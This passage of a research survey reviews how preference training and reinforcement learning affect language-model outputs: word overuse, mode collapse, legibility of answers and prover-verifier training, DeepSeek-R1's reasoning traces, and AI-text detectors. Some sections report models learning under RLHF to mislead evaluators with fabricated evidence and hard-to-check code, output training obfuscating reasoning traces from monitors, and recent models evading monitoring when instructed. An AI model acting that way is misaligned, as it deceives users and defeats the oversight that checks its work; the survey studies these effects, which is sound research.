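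**Tests on more models.** Two 2026 papers from the same university extend the comparison to six model families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, had the base and instruct versions continue 42,000 abstracts. For each word, they found the share of 50-token passages containing it in the human text (h), the base model's text (b) and the instruct model's text (i). The word's score is

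$$\min(i-h,\;i-b)-\max(0,\;b-h)$$

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's rate is 10 points above the human rate and 8 points above the base model's. The word's score is the smaller of these gaps, 8, minus the 2 points by which the base model already exceeded people, which gives 6. A high score therefore means that a word became too common after the base stage.

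The highest-scoring words are ordinary ones, including "to", "these", "this", "furthermore", "such", "research" and "additionally". "Nuanced" is not in the top 20 because the score counts percentage points, and a rare word can become many times more frequent without gaining even one percentage point. Juzek and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate wording that was already typical of scientific prose.

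Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used the same score to compare the families. In every family, the instruct version's text showed a stronger shift than the base version's, from 1.19 times as strong in Llama to 1.73 times in Falcon. The score picks out words that instruct models use more, so a ratio above 1 is largely a result of the method, and the differences between families are more informative. They also found that most instruct models had moved towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance", which English speakers have long associated with formality and status.

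Both papers attribute this shift to preference training, but Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning. Based on the results, post-training very likely causes much of the overuse, but it is still unclear how much comes from raters' choices.

### Variety

In a 2025 study of the loss of variety, Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the example of asking a model five times for a joke about coffee. All five answers are the same joke, that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

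*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an important early comparison because it examined supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as separate stages. Models with RLHF performed better than models with supervised fine-tuning alone on inputs unlike their training data, but their output was less varied, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

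Later work has made the role of each stage less clear-cut. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through several kinds of post-training. Its Think version first learned from reasoning traces written by two other models, while its Instruct version learned from a broader mix of sources. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much those answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

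| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Preference training reduced variety most in the Instruct version, which still had variety to lose. The Think version had already lost most of its variety by imitating only two models. So studies that attribute the loss to DPO and studies that attribute it to supervised fine-tuning may both be right about the models they tested. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data.

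Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes will also give fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring variety only among correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. For stories, which have no correct answer, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions to the base model more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for either trained version, so someone who asks a trained version for 16 stories gets much the same story repeatedly.

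The repetition is easy to miss because the wording still varies. In the Think version's stories, measured variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in phrasing but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in meaning.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, looked at variety of grammar across a whole collection of texts. They had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, then used a detailed computer grammar of English to label every construction and type of word. Their main measure was the Shannon index,

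$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where p_i is the share of all labels that belong to type i. Four constructions in equal use give an index of 1.39. If one of them accounts for 85% and the others for 5% each, the index drops to 0.59.

The index was lower for instruct models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 than for base models from 2023, in grammar and especially in types of words. The newer models also wrote longer sentences, averaging 26 to 30 tokens instead of 18 or 19, and hardly any short ones. They used more descriptive phrases, such as "historical epics", and fewer names, dates and other specifics.

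This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two groups of models also differ in age, size, developer and prompt. The base models continued a headline and three opening words, while the instruct models had to write as a "professional journalist" and produce a single paragraph of several sentences. Those instructions alone could lead to longer and more uniform sentences. The fall in word variety is consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' result, because a model can vary its phrasing across 16 answers and still use a narrow range of word types across thousands of articles.

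### Why variety falls

Raters may prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and use the probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical it is. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal model gives

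$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their starting probabilities to the power γ. Take three equally funny jokes that the starting model tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time:

| γ | Joke A (%) | Joke B (%) | Joke C (%) |
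|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 78 | 17 | 5 |
| 10 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, where both answers had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But α may partly reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and completeness, and a base model may give higher probabilities to clear text. The estimates also use average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they can't be used directly in the formula to predict γ for a real model.

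The training method may also be a cause. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes bias to the KL penalty, which passes the starting model's leanings on to the trained model. In theory, this can reduce a minority preference to 0% even if the reward model is accurate. The two explanations are compatible, since a bias in the ratings would add to the penalty's effect.

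Training may narrow a model's default answers without erasing the alternatives. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between the options models can describe and the ones they choose. When asked to choose at random with equal chances, instruct models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, the odds in favour of one option were over a million to one, so making the sampling more random would hardly help.

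Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is run can't restore variety on its own. Turning off the Think version's reasoning traces made no difference on most tasks and slightly increased variety in stories. They did not try asking for several answers at once, as verbalized sampling does, and the results of that method suggest that their conclusion is too strong.

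## Whether preferred answers are easier to understand and check

If raters prefer clear answers, training on their choices should make answers clearer. But raters also respond to length and layout, and people can like an answer without understanding it or noticing its mistakes. Testing whether this training makes answers clearer therefore requires measuring how well people understand and check them, separately from which ones they prefer.

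### What the early evaluations measured

Stiennon and colleagues came closest to such a measure among the early RLHF researchers. Besides asking raters which summary they preferred, they had them score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coherence meant how easy the summary was to read on its own. A summary scored 1 if it was impossible to understand, 4 if confusing phrasing made it a bit hard to understand, and 7 if it was perfectly clear.

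The models trained on human feedback beat the supervised models on all four scores, most of all on coverage. Every model scored high on coherence, which left little room for improvement. The largest RLHF model's summaries got a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the human-written summaries.

One of the posts came from a man asking for advice about a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary mentioned the date, the beach and his request for advice. The RLHF model's summary added that this was his first ever date, that they would cycle there, and that he was nervous and excited. Both summaries are easy to read, and the second is better because it includes more of the post.

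As a rough check of comprehension, raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post or compared the two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities raters might have missed if they had read the post first. Preferences collected this way probably reward legibility more than quick choices between two answers do.

Ouyang and colleagues provide less evidence on this question. Their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The raters also scored overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it followed the instruction, obeyed explicit limits, was appropriate for a customer assistant or made things up. None of the questions was about clarity. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided,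 InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An answer that does what the user asked is probably easier to follow than one that goes off topic, but these ratings don't measure that.

Gude and colleagues measured sentence lengths, and Clark and colleagues counted difficult constructions, but neither group isolated the effect of preference training or tested readers. Their measurements therefore also don't establish whether preferred answers are easier to understand and check.

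### When approval rises but correctness does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

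Both models had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

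| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

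Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF, and less effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540). Nine of the ten programmers made more errors, but with so few people the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

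The evaluators' comments suggest that the reading model's arguments became easier to follow but harder to check. Before RLHF, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model's argument cited figures for economic benefits in Britain and Australia. Wen and colleagues describe these figures as fabricated, but an evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was right.

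The programs became harder to follow and check. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, which are short named pieces of code that each do one job, and more complicated branching. In one pair of incorrect programs, the earlier model had put its main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model had written nested loops and conditions, and evaluators turned to running tests. Its program passed all of their tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

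This result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than the reading result. The reward for passing two simple tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). But the training rewarded almost exactly what the evaluators would check and gave no credit for readable code, whereas raters comparing two programs might well prefer the tidier one.

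The reading task has a different weakness. Wen and colleagues list the model's training input as the question and the two answers, without the passage, and the input they list for the task-specific reward model also omits it. On that description, the reward model couldn't check a quotation against the source, and the reading model had little information for choosing an answer. Improving the argument was therefore much easier than improving the choice. The evaluators had the passage but not enough time to read all of it, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. People who know the subject, or have an hour to spare, might do much better.

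Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the other rewards. The programming evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. In the reading task, however, the arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer. Most of the harm in the main experiments therefore seems to come from the rewards used there rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

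### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding only correct answers can make explanations harder to understand and check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school word problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models.

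Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. They call the strong model the prover and the weak one the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject wrong ones, even those written to fool it (soundness). The training works in rounds:

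1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the same kind of loss as a reward model in RLHF.
3. The prover trains in two roles, which its prompt sets. In the "helpful" role, it gets the highest rewards for correct solutions with high verifier scores. In the "sneaky" role, it gets them for wrong solutions with high verifier scores.
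4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

A solution's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the average for its batch, which contains solutions to the same problem in the same role. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
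|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, even a correct solution loses a point if its score is below average. The sneaky role gives the verifier mistakes to learn from, and earlier tricks become less effective with each round. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. One from the third round multiplies correctly but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gives 75 for her father's age.

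The helpful solutions became more explicit. Before this training, the model solved the same problem with two short calculations. After five rounds, it gave Aliya's age, then used the stated relationships to work out Shawna's age and her father's.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether this helped people by collecting nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, the solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, whose training material included human-written derivations. The game therefore raised the model's accuracy without a lasting loss of legibility, but it did not make the text easier to check than it was at the start.

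Prover-verifier training also lowered accuracy somewhat. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that Kirchner and colleagues' model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax. According to OpenAI's summary, the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

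The size of the verifier mattered too. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable, and one solution was full of announcements that it would introduce useful concepts and notation. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, and the solutions were difficult to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

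They also tried a version closer to RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. Without a separate reward for correctness, the prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Repeated rounds made the verifier harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This result for people and the evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for them to judge come from the same flawed pilot study. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

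### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn an accurate but unreadable solution into a clear one. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver only for correct answers, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer and earn a high score from a smaller verifier. As in the original game, a sneaky version wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers, which the verifier learned to reject.

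On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver, based on Llama 2 7B Chat, got 57.0% right, and 56.9% after the translator rewrote its solutions. A version of the ordinary game with the same starting model got 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of this gap could arise because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

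Readers also can't treat a translated solution as a record of how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which theirs did 99.8% of the time. A translator can meet that definition and still replace every step with a different argument.

Both methods were designed for problems with known answers, which provide the labels for training the verifier. Essays and advice usually have no such answers, so developers would need some other way to decide which convincing texts to reward.

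## How reinforcement learning changes the wording of reasoning traces

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible. Developers train reasoning models mostly with the same kind of reward, so their traces could become unintelligible too.

### Training on checkable answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give a detailed account of this training. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, and turned it into a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it any example solutions. The training repeats these steps:

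1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, and an instruction to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.
2. It writes 16 responses.
3. A program rewards each response for a correct answer and for using the tags. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests.
4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

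The size of each adjustment depends on the response's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the other responses to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 responses use the tags but only four are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Because the advantage applies to the whole response, training reinforces everything in a correct response, including phrases that contributed nothing, and discourages a clear explanation that ends in a wrong answer.

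Unlike a reward model in RLHF, the checking program does not score the wording of the trace, so the wording affects the reward only if it changes whether the answer is correct. Guo and colleagues left the reasoning unconstrained because they thought human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, having found that language models learn to exploit them.

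The KL penalty did little to preserve the base model's style. It could slow the model's drift from that style but not prevent it, because Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step training run.

### What happened to R1-Zero's traces

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew much longer, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and were hard to read. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not penalize switching languages if the answer was right.

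Other changes made the traces sound more like a person thinking aloud. The researchers counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. In the middle of one algebra problem, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

Longer traces contain more of almost every word, so length probably explains part of this increase. "Wait" became much more common after step 8,000, and the researchers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which made responses much longer. The base model's training data also already included a lot of written reasoning and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing style more common rather than produced a new one.

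### How DeepSeek made R1's traces readable

For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand edited traces, so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that wrote more readably. They collected R1-Zero traces that reached correct answers and filtered out repetitive or mixed-language text. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples for rewriting more traces, and people checked the results.

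The researchers also added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language. For an English question, a 200-word trace with 180 English words would earn 0.9. In a later round of fine-tuning, they discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, whereas R1 uses "I" more often. Guo and colleagues wanted R1 to write this way because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. They warn that such reasoning may also lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that its vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. People rewrote examples to sound more human, and much of what sounds human in R1's traces comes from that rewriting.

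The results at successive stages seem to show a high price for readability:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| Base model after the readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

But the drop from 77.9% to 59.0% does not measure the effect of readable wording on accuracy, because R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model in the second row had only learned from a small set of examples. The final R1 slightly outscored R1-Zero on AIME but remained about four points behind on GPQA Diamond. The win rates are not evidence about traces either, because the judge saw only the text after the trace, where R1-Zero gave little more than the answer.

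In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Without it, the model's traces increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. A trace written in one language can still be hard to follow.

### How often traces are illegible

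Two evaluations of R1's traces reached almost opposite results. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another reasoning model, often produced random words, nonsensical phrases and non-English characters before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones with similar training. Accuracy fell by 53% when Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, which he took as a sign that the illegible parts helped.

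The R1 results turned out to depend on the company running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and some set it up badly. A writer using the name nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test with a different host and described the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both tests used 100 GPQA Diamond questions without the answer choices, with three responses to each. GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores for less legible text:

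| Host | Average illegibility score | Correct answers (%) | Incorrect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon, used by Jose | 4.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Novita, used by nostalgebraist | 2.3 | 40.5 | 28.8 |

When Novita hosted R1, no trace scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were wordy or convoluted rather than gibberish. The remaining answers were partially correct. The better accuracy suggests that Novita was running R1 properly and Targon was not. Jose replied that he was convinced and that bad hosting had contaminated his results. He still thinks models may make some use of illegible text, but his R1 figures are no longer good evidence that reinforcement learning produces it.

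Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found almost no illegible text in R1's traces. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro give each trace two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the reasoning, which must be in the user's language. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in the wrong language could therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The researchers tested the scoring by encoding traces, filling them with nonsense words or removing steps, and the appropriate score fell each time.

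On difficult questions, five reasoning models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. R1 scored 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, although some of its traces switched to Chinese and some left out most of the necessary calculations.

These scores are compatible with the poor ratings that readers gave R1's traces in Bhambri and colleagues' study, because the scoring does not penalize long traces or wrong turns. A person could follow every sentence and still find the whole trace exhausting. The judge may also follow dense text that many people could not. Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to correct answers, to avoid measuring a model's confusion on problems it couldn't solve. This could have excluded illegible text, since about 70% of the least legible traces in Jose's R1 data ended in wrong answers.

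Stronger examples of strange wording come from OpenAI's models. A contributor to the forum discussion *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes a trace from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that contains "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The contributor doubts that such phrases are an efficient code, since o3 repeats words, and suggests that its writing drifted because nothing rewarded a human style. Such drift could happen under GRPO, which rewards whole responses, because a useless phrase that appears in several successful traces becomes more common along with the useful text around it. OpenAI has not published o3's training in enough detail to test this idea. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and detecting it with language models.

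### Whether traces help weaker models

Roytburg and colleagues introduced transfer utility, a measure of how well weaker models can use the openings of a trace. They gave each of 12 open-weight models 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 law-school logic questions, and collected 84,396 traces.

The test used only problems that all 12 models had solved, and each opening of a trace was about three sentences longer than the last. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, were given these openings and could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. A trace scores about 50% if a small model fails with less than half of it and succeeds with more, and close to zero if the model needs the last sentence.

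| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for length (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 1 |

The three models with the longest traces also had the most useful traces. Length doesn't fully explain this, because the usefulness ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers corrected for length. The ranking also changed little when they left out openings that already contained the answer.

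The correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility is weaker evidence than it looks. Roytburg and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36, which is very narrow for a comparison of 12 models. The models' overall ranks on the two measures have a correlation of only about −0.17. The −0.39 figure probably comes from counting each model's results on each set of problems separately.

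In mathematics, transfer utility better predicted whether a weak model could check a trace. When the researchers planted errors, weak models raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong). For science questions, the relationship disappeared after a correction for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts they needed.

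This study used only models as readers, and R1's traces suggest that people respond differently. These traces ranked third for usefulness to small models, but Bhambri and colleagues' participants found them the most tiring. A small model can process several thousand tokens of repetition without tiring. Adding an ordinary reward model would not necessarily make traces more useful either, because two reward models' scores for individual traces had almost no correlation with transfer utility.

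### How training on answers can change the trace

Developers can apply preference training to a reasoning model's final answer and leave the trace unscored. The training can still change the trace, because the same parameters produce both.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that supervising a model's answers can obfuscate its reasoning traces. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking traces as well. Rewarding an answer also reinforces the kinds of trace that tend to lead to it, because the trace comes before the answer and influences it.

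Suppose half of a model's traces on medical questions include the remark "I should be cautious here". Cautious answers follow 90% of those traces and 50% of the others. If training rewards only cautious answers, 64% of the rewarded responses contain the remark, compared with half of all responses. Training on the rewarded responses therefore makes the remark more common, although nobody scored the trace. A preference for confident or polite answers could affect a trace's tone in the same way, but the paper is about safety. Its experiments show that training on answers alone can produce traces that hide bad behaviour from a monitor.

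When Guo and colleagues trained R1, their reward model for helpfulness scored only the text after the trace, to limit interference with the reasoning. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit the reward model. Their safety reward, however, covered the trace as well as the answer, so it could shape the trace directly.

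OpenAI has also investigated what happened after graders accidentally saw models' traces during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and that a score for how well monitors could use the traces stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. Smaller changes in wording could still have gone unnoticed.

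### Summaries and recent models

According to Roytburg and colleagues, the APIs for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash provide only summaries of the models' traces. This is probably partly to spare users thousands of tokens of false starts, and partly to keep rivals from training their own models on the full traces. When DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1's development, most of them reasoning traces, the smaller models became much better at reasoning.

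The summary is written separately from the reasoning trace, under its own instructions. When DeepSeek prepared R1's starting examples, it had another model turn R1-Zero's traces into solutions. It instructed that model to write clean, concise text without colloquial language, add no new steps, and never mention a "thought process". A solution written this way can read like a textbook even if the trace switched between two languages, so its style is poor evidence of the trace's style.

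Outsiders learn about hidden reasoning traces largely from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, notes some increase in illegible thinking. Most of this was highly compressed reasoning rather than text that nobody could understand.

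A trace can also be easy to read yet reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces, and better at controlling what they contain. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, although the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Anthropic likewise ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what their reasoning contains.

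## Whether preference-trained text is closer to human writing

The usual RLHF objective does not reward resemblance to human writing, but training could still produce it as a side effect, for instance if raters preferred natural prose. Researchers have looked for such an effect using detectors, counts of grammatical features, overlap with large collections of human text, and data from psychology experiments. In most of their results, text becomes less like human writing after post-training, though conversation is a partial exception. It is much harder to establish how much of that change comes from RLHF.

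### How detectors work

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. People tend to choose more surprising words than language models do, so very predictable text is more likely to come from a machine. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reviews several methods that rely on this. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how far its probability falls, because almost any change to machine text tends to make it less probable. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measure without rewriting anything. At each position, it compares the log probability of the actual token with the average for the tokens that the scoring model might have chosen there:

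$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_t\big(\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})-\mu_t\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

Here μ_t is that average and σ_t is the standard deviation around it. Suppose the scoring model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so that the average log probability is −0.80. The most likely word has a log probability of −0.36, which raises the score, while the least likely has −2.30, which lowers the score a lot. A text made up mostly of likely words gets a high score, and the detector labels it as machine-written.

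To build a trained detector, developers instead collect many texts, label each one as human or machine, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The commercial products Pangram and GPTZero both work this way. According to Xu and Zubiaga, GPTZero also takes account of how random the wording is and how much the sentences differ from one another. Trained detectors do very well on texts like their training examples, but *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* warns that they tend to overfit to particular subjects and need retraining as new models appear. Their scores therefore depend partly on which machine texts the developers collected.

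### Llama-7B before and after RLHF

Xu and Zubiaga tested three versions of Llama-7B. With training on general instructions, the model's text became easier to detect at each stage, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.91. On questions from Stack Exchange, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.84 after RLHF.

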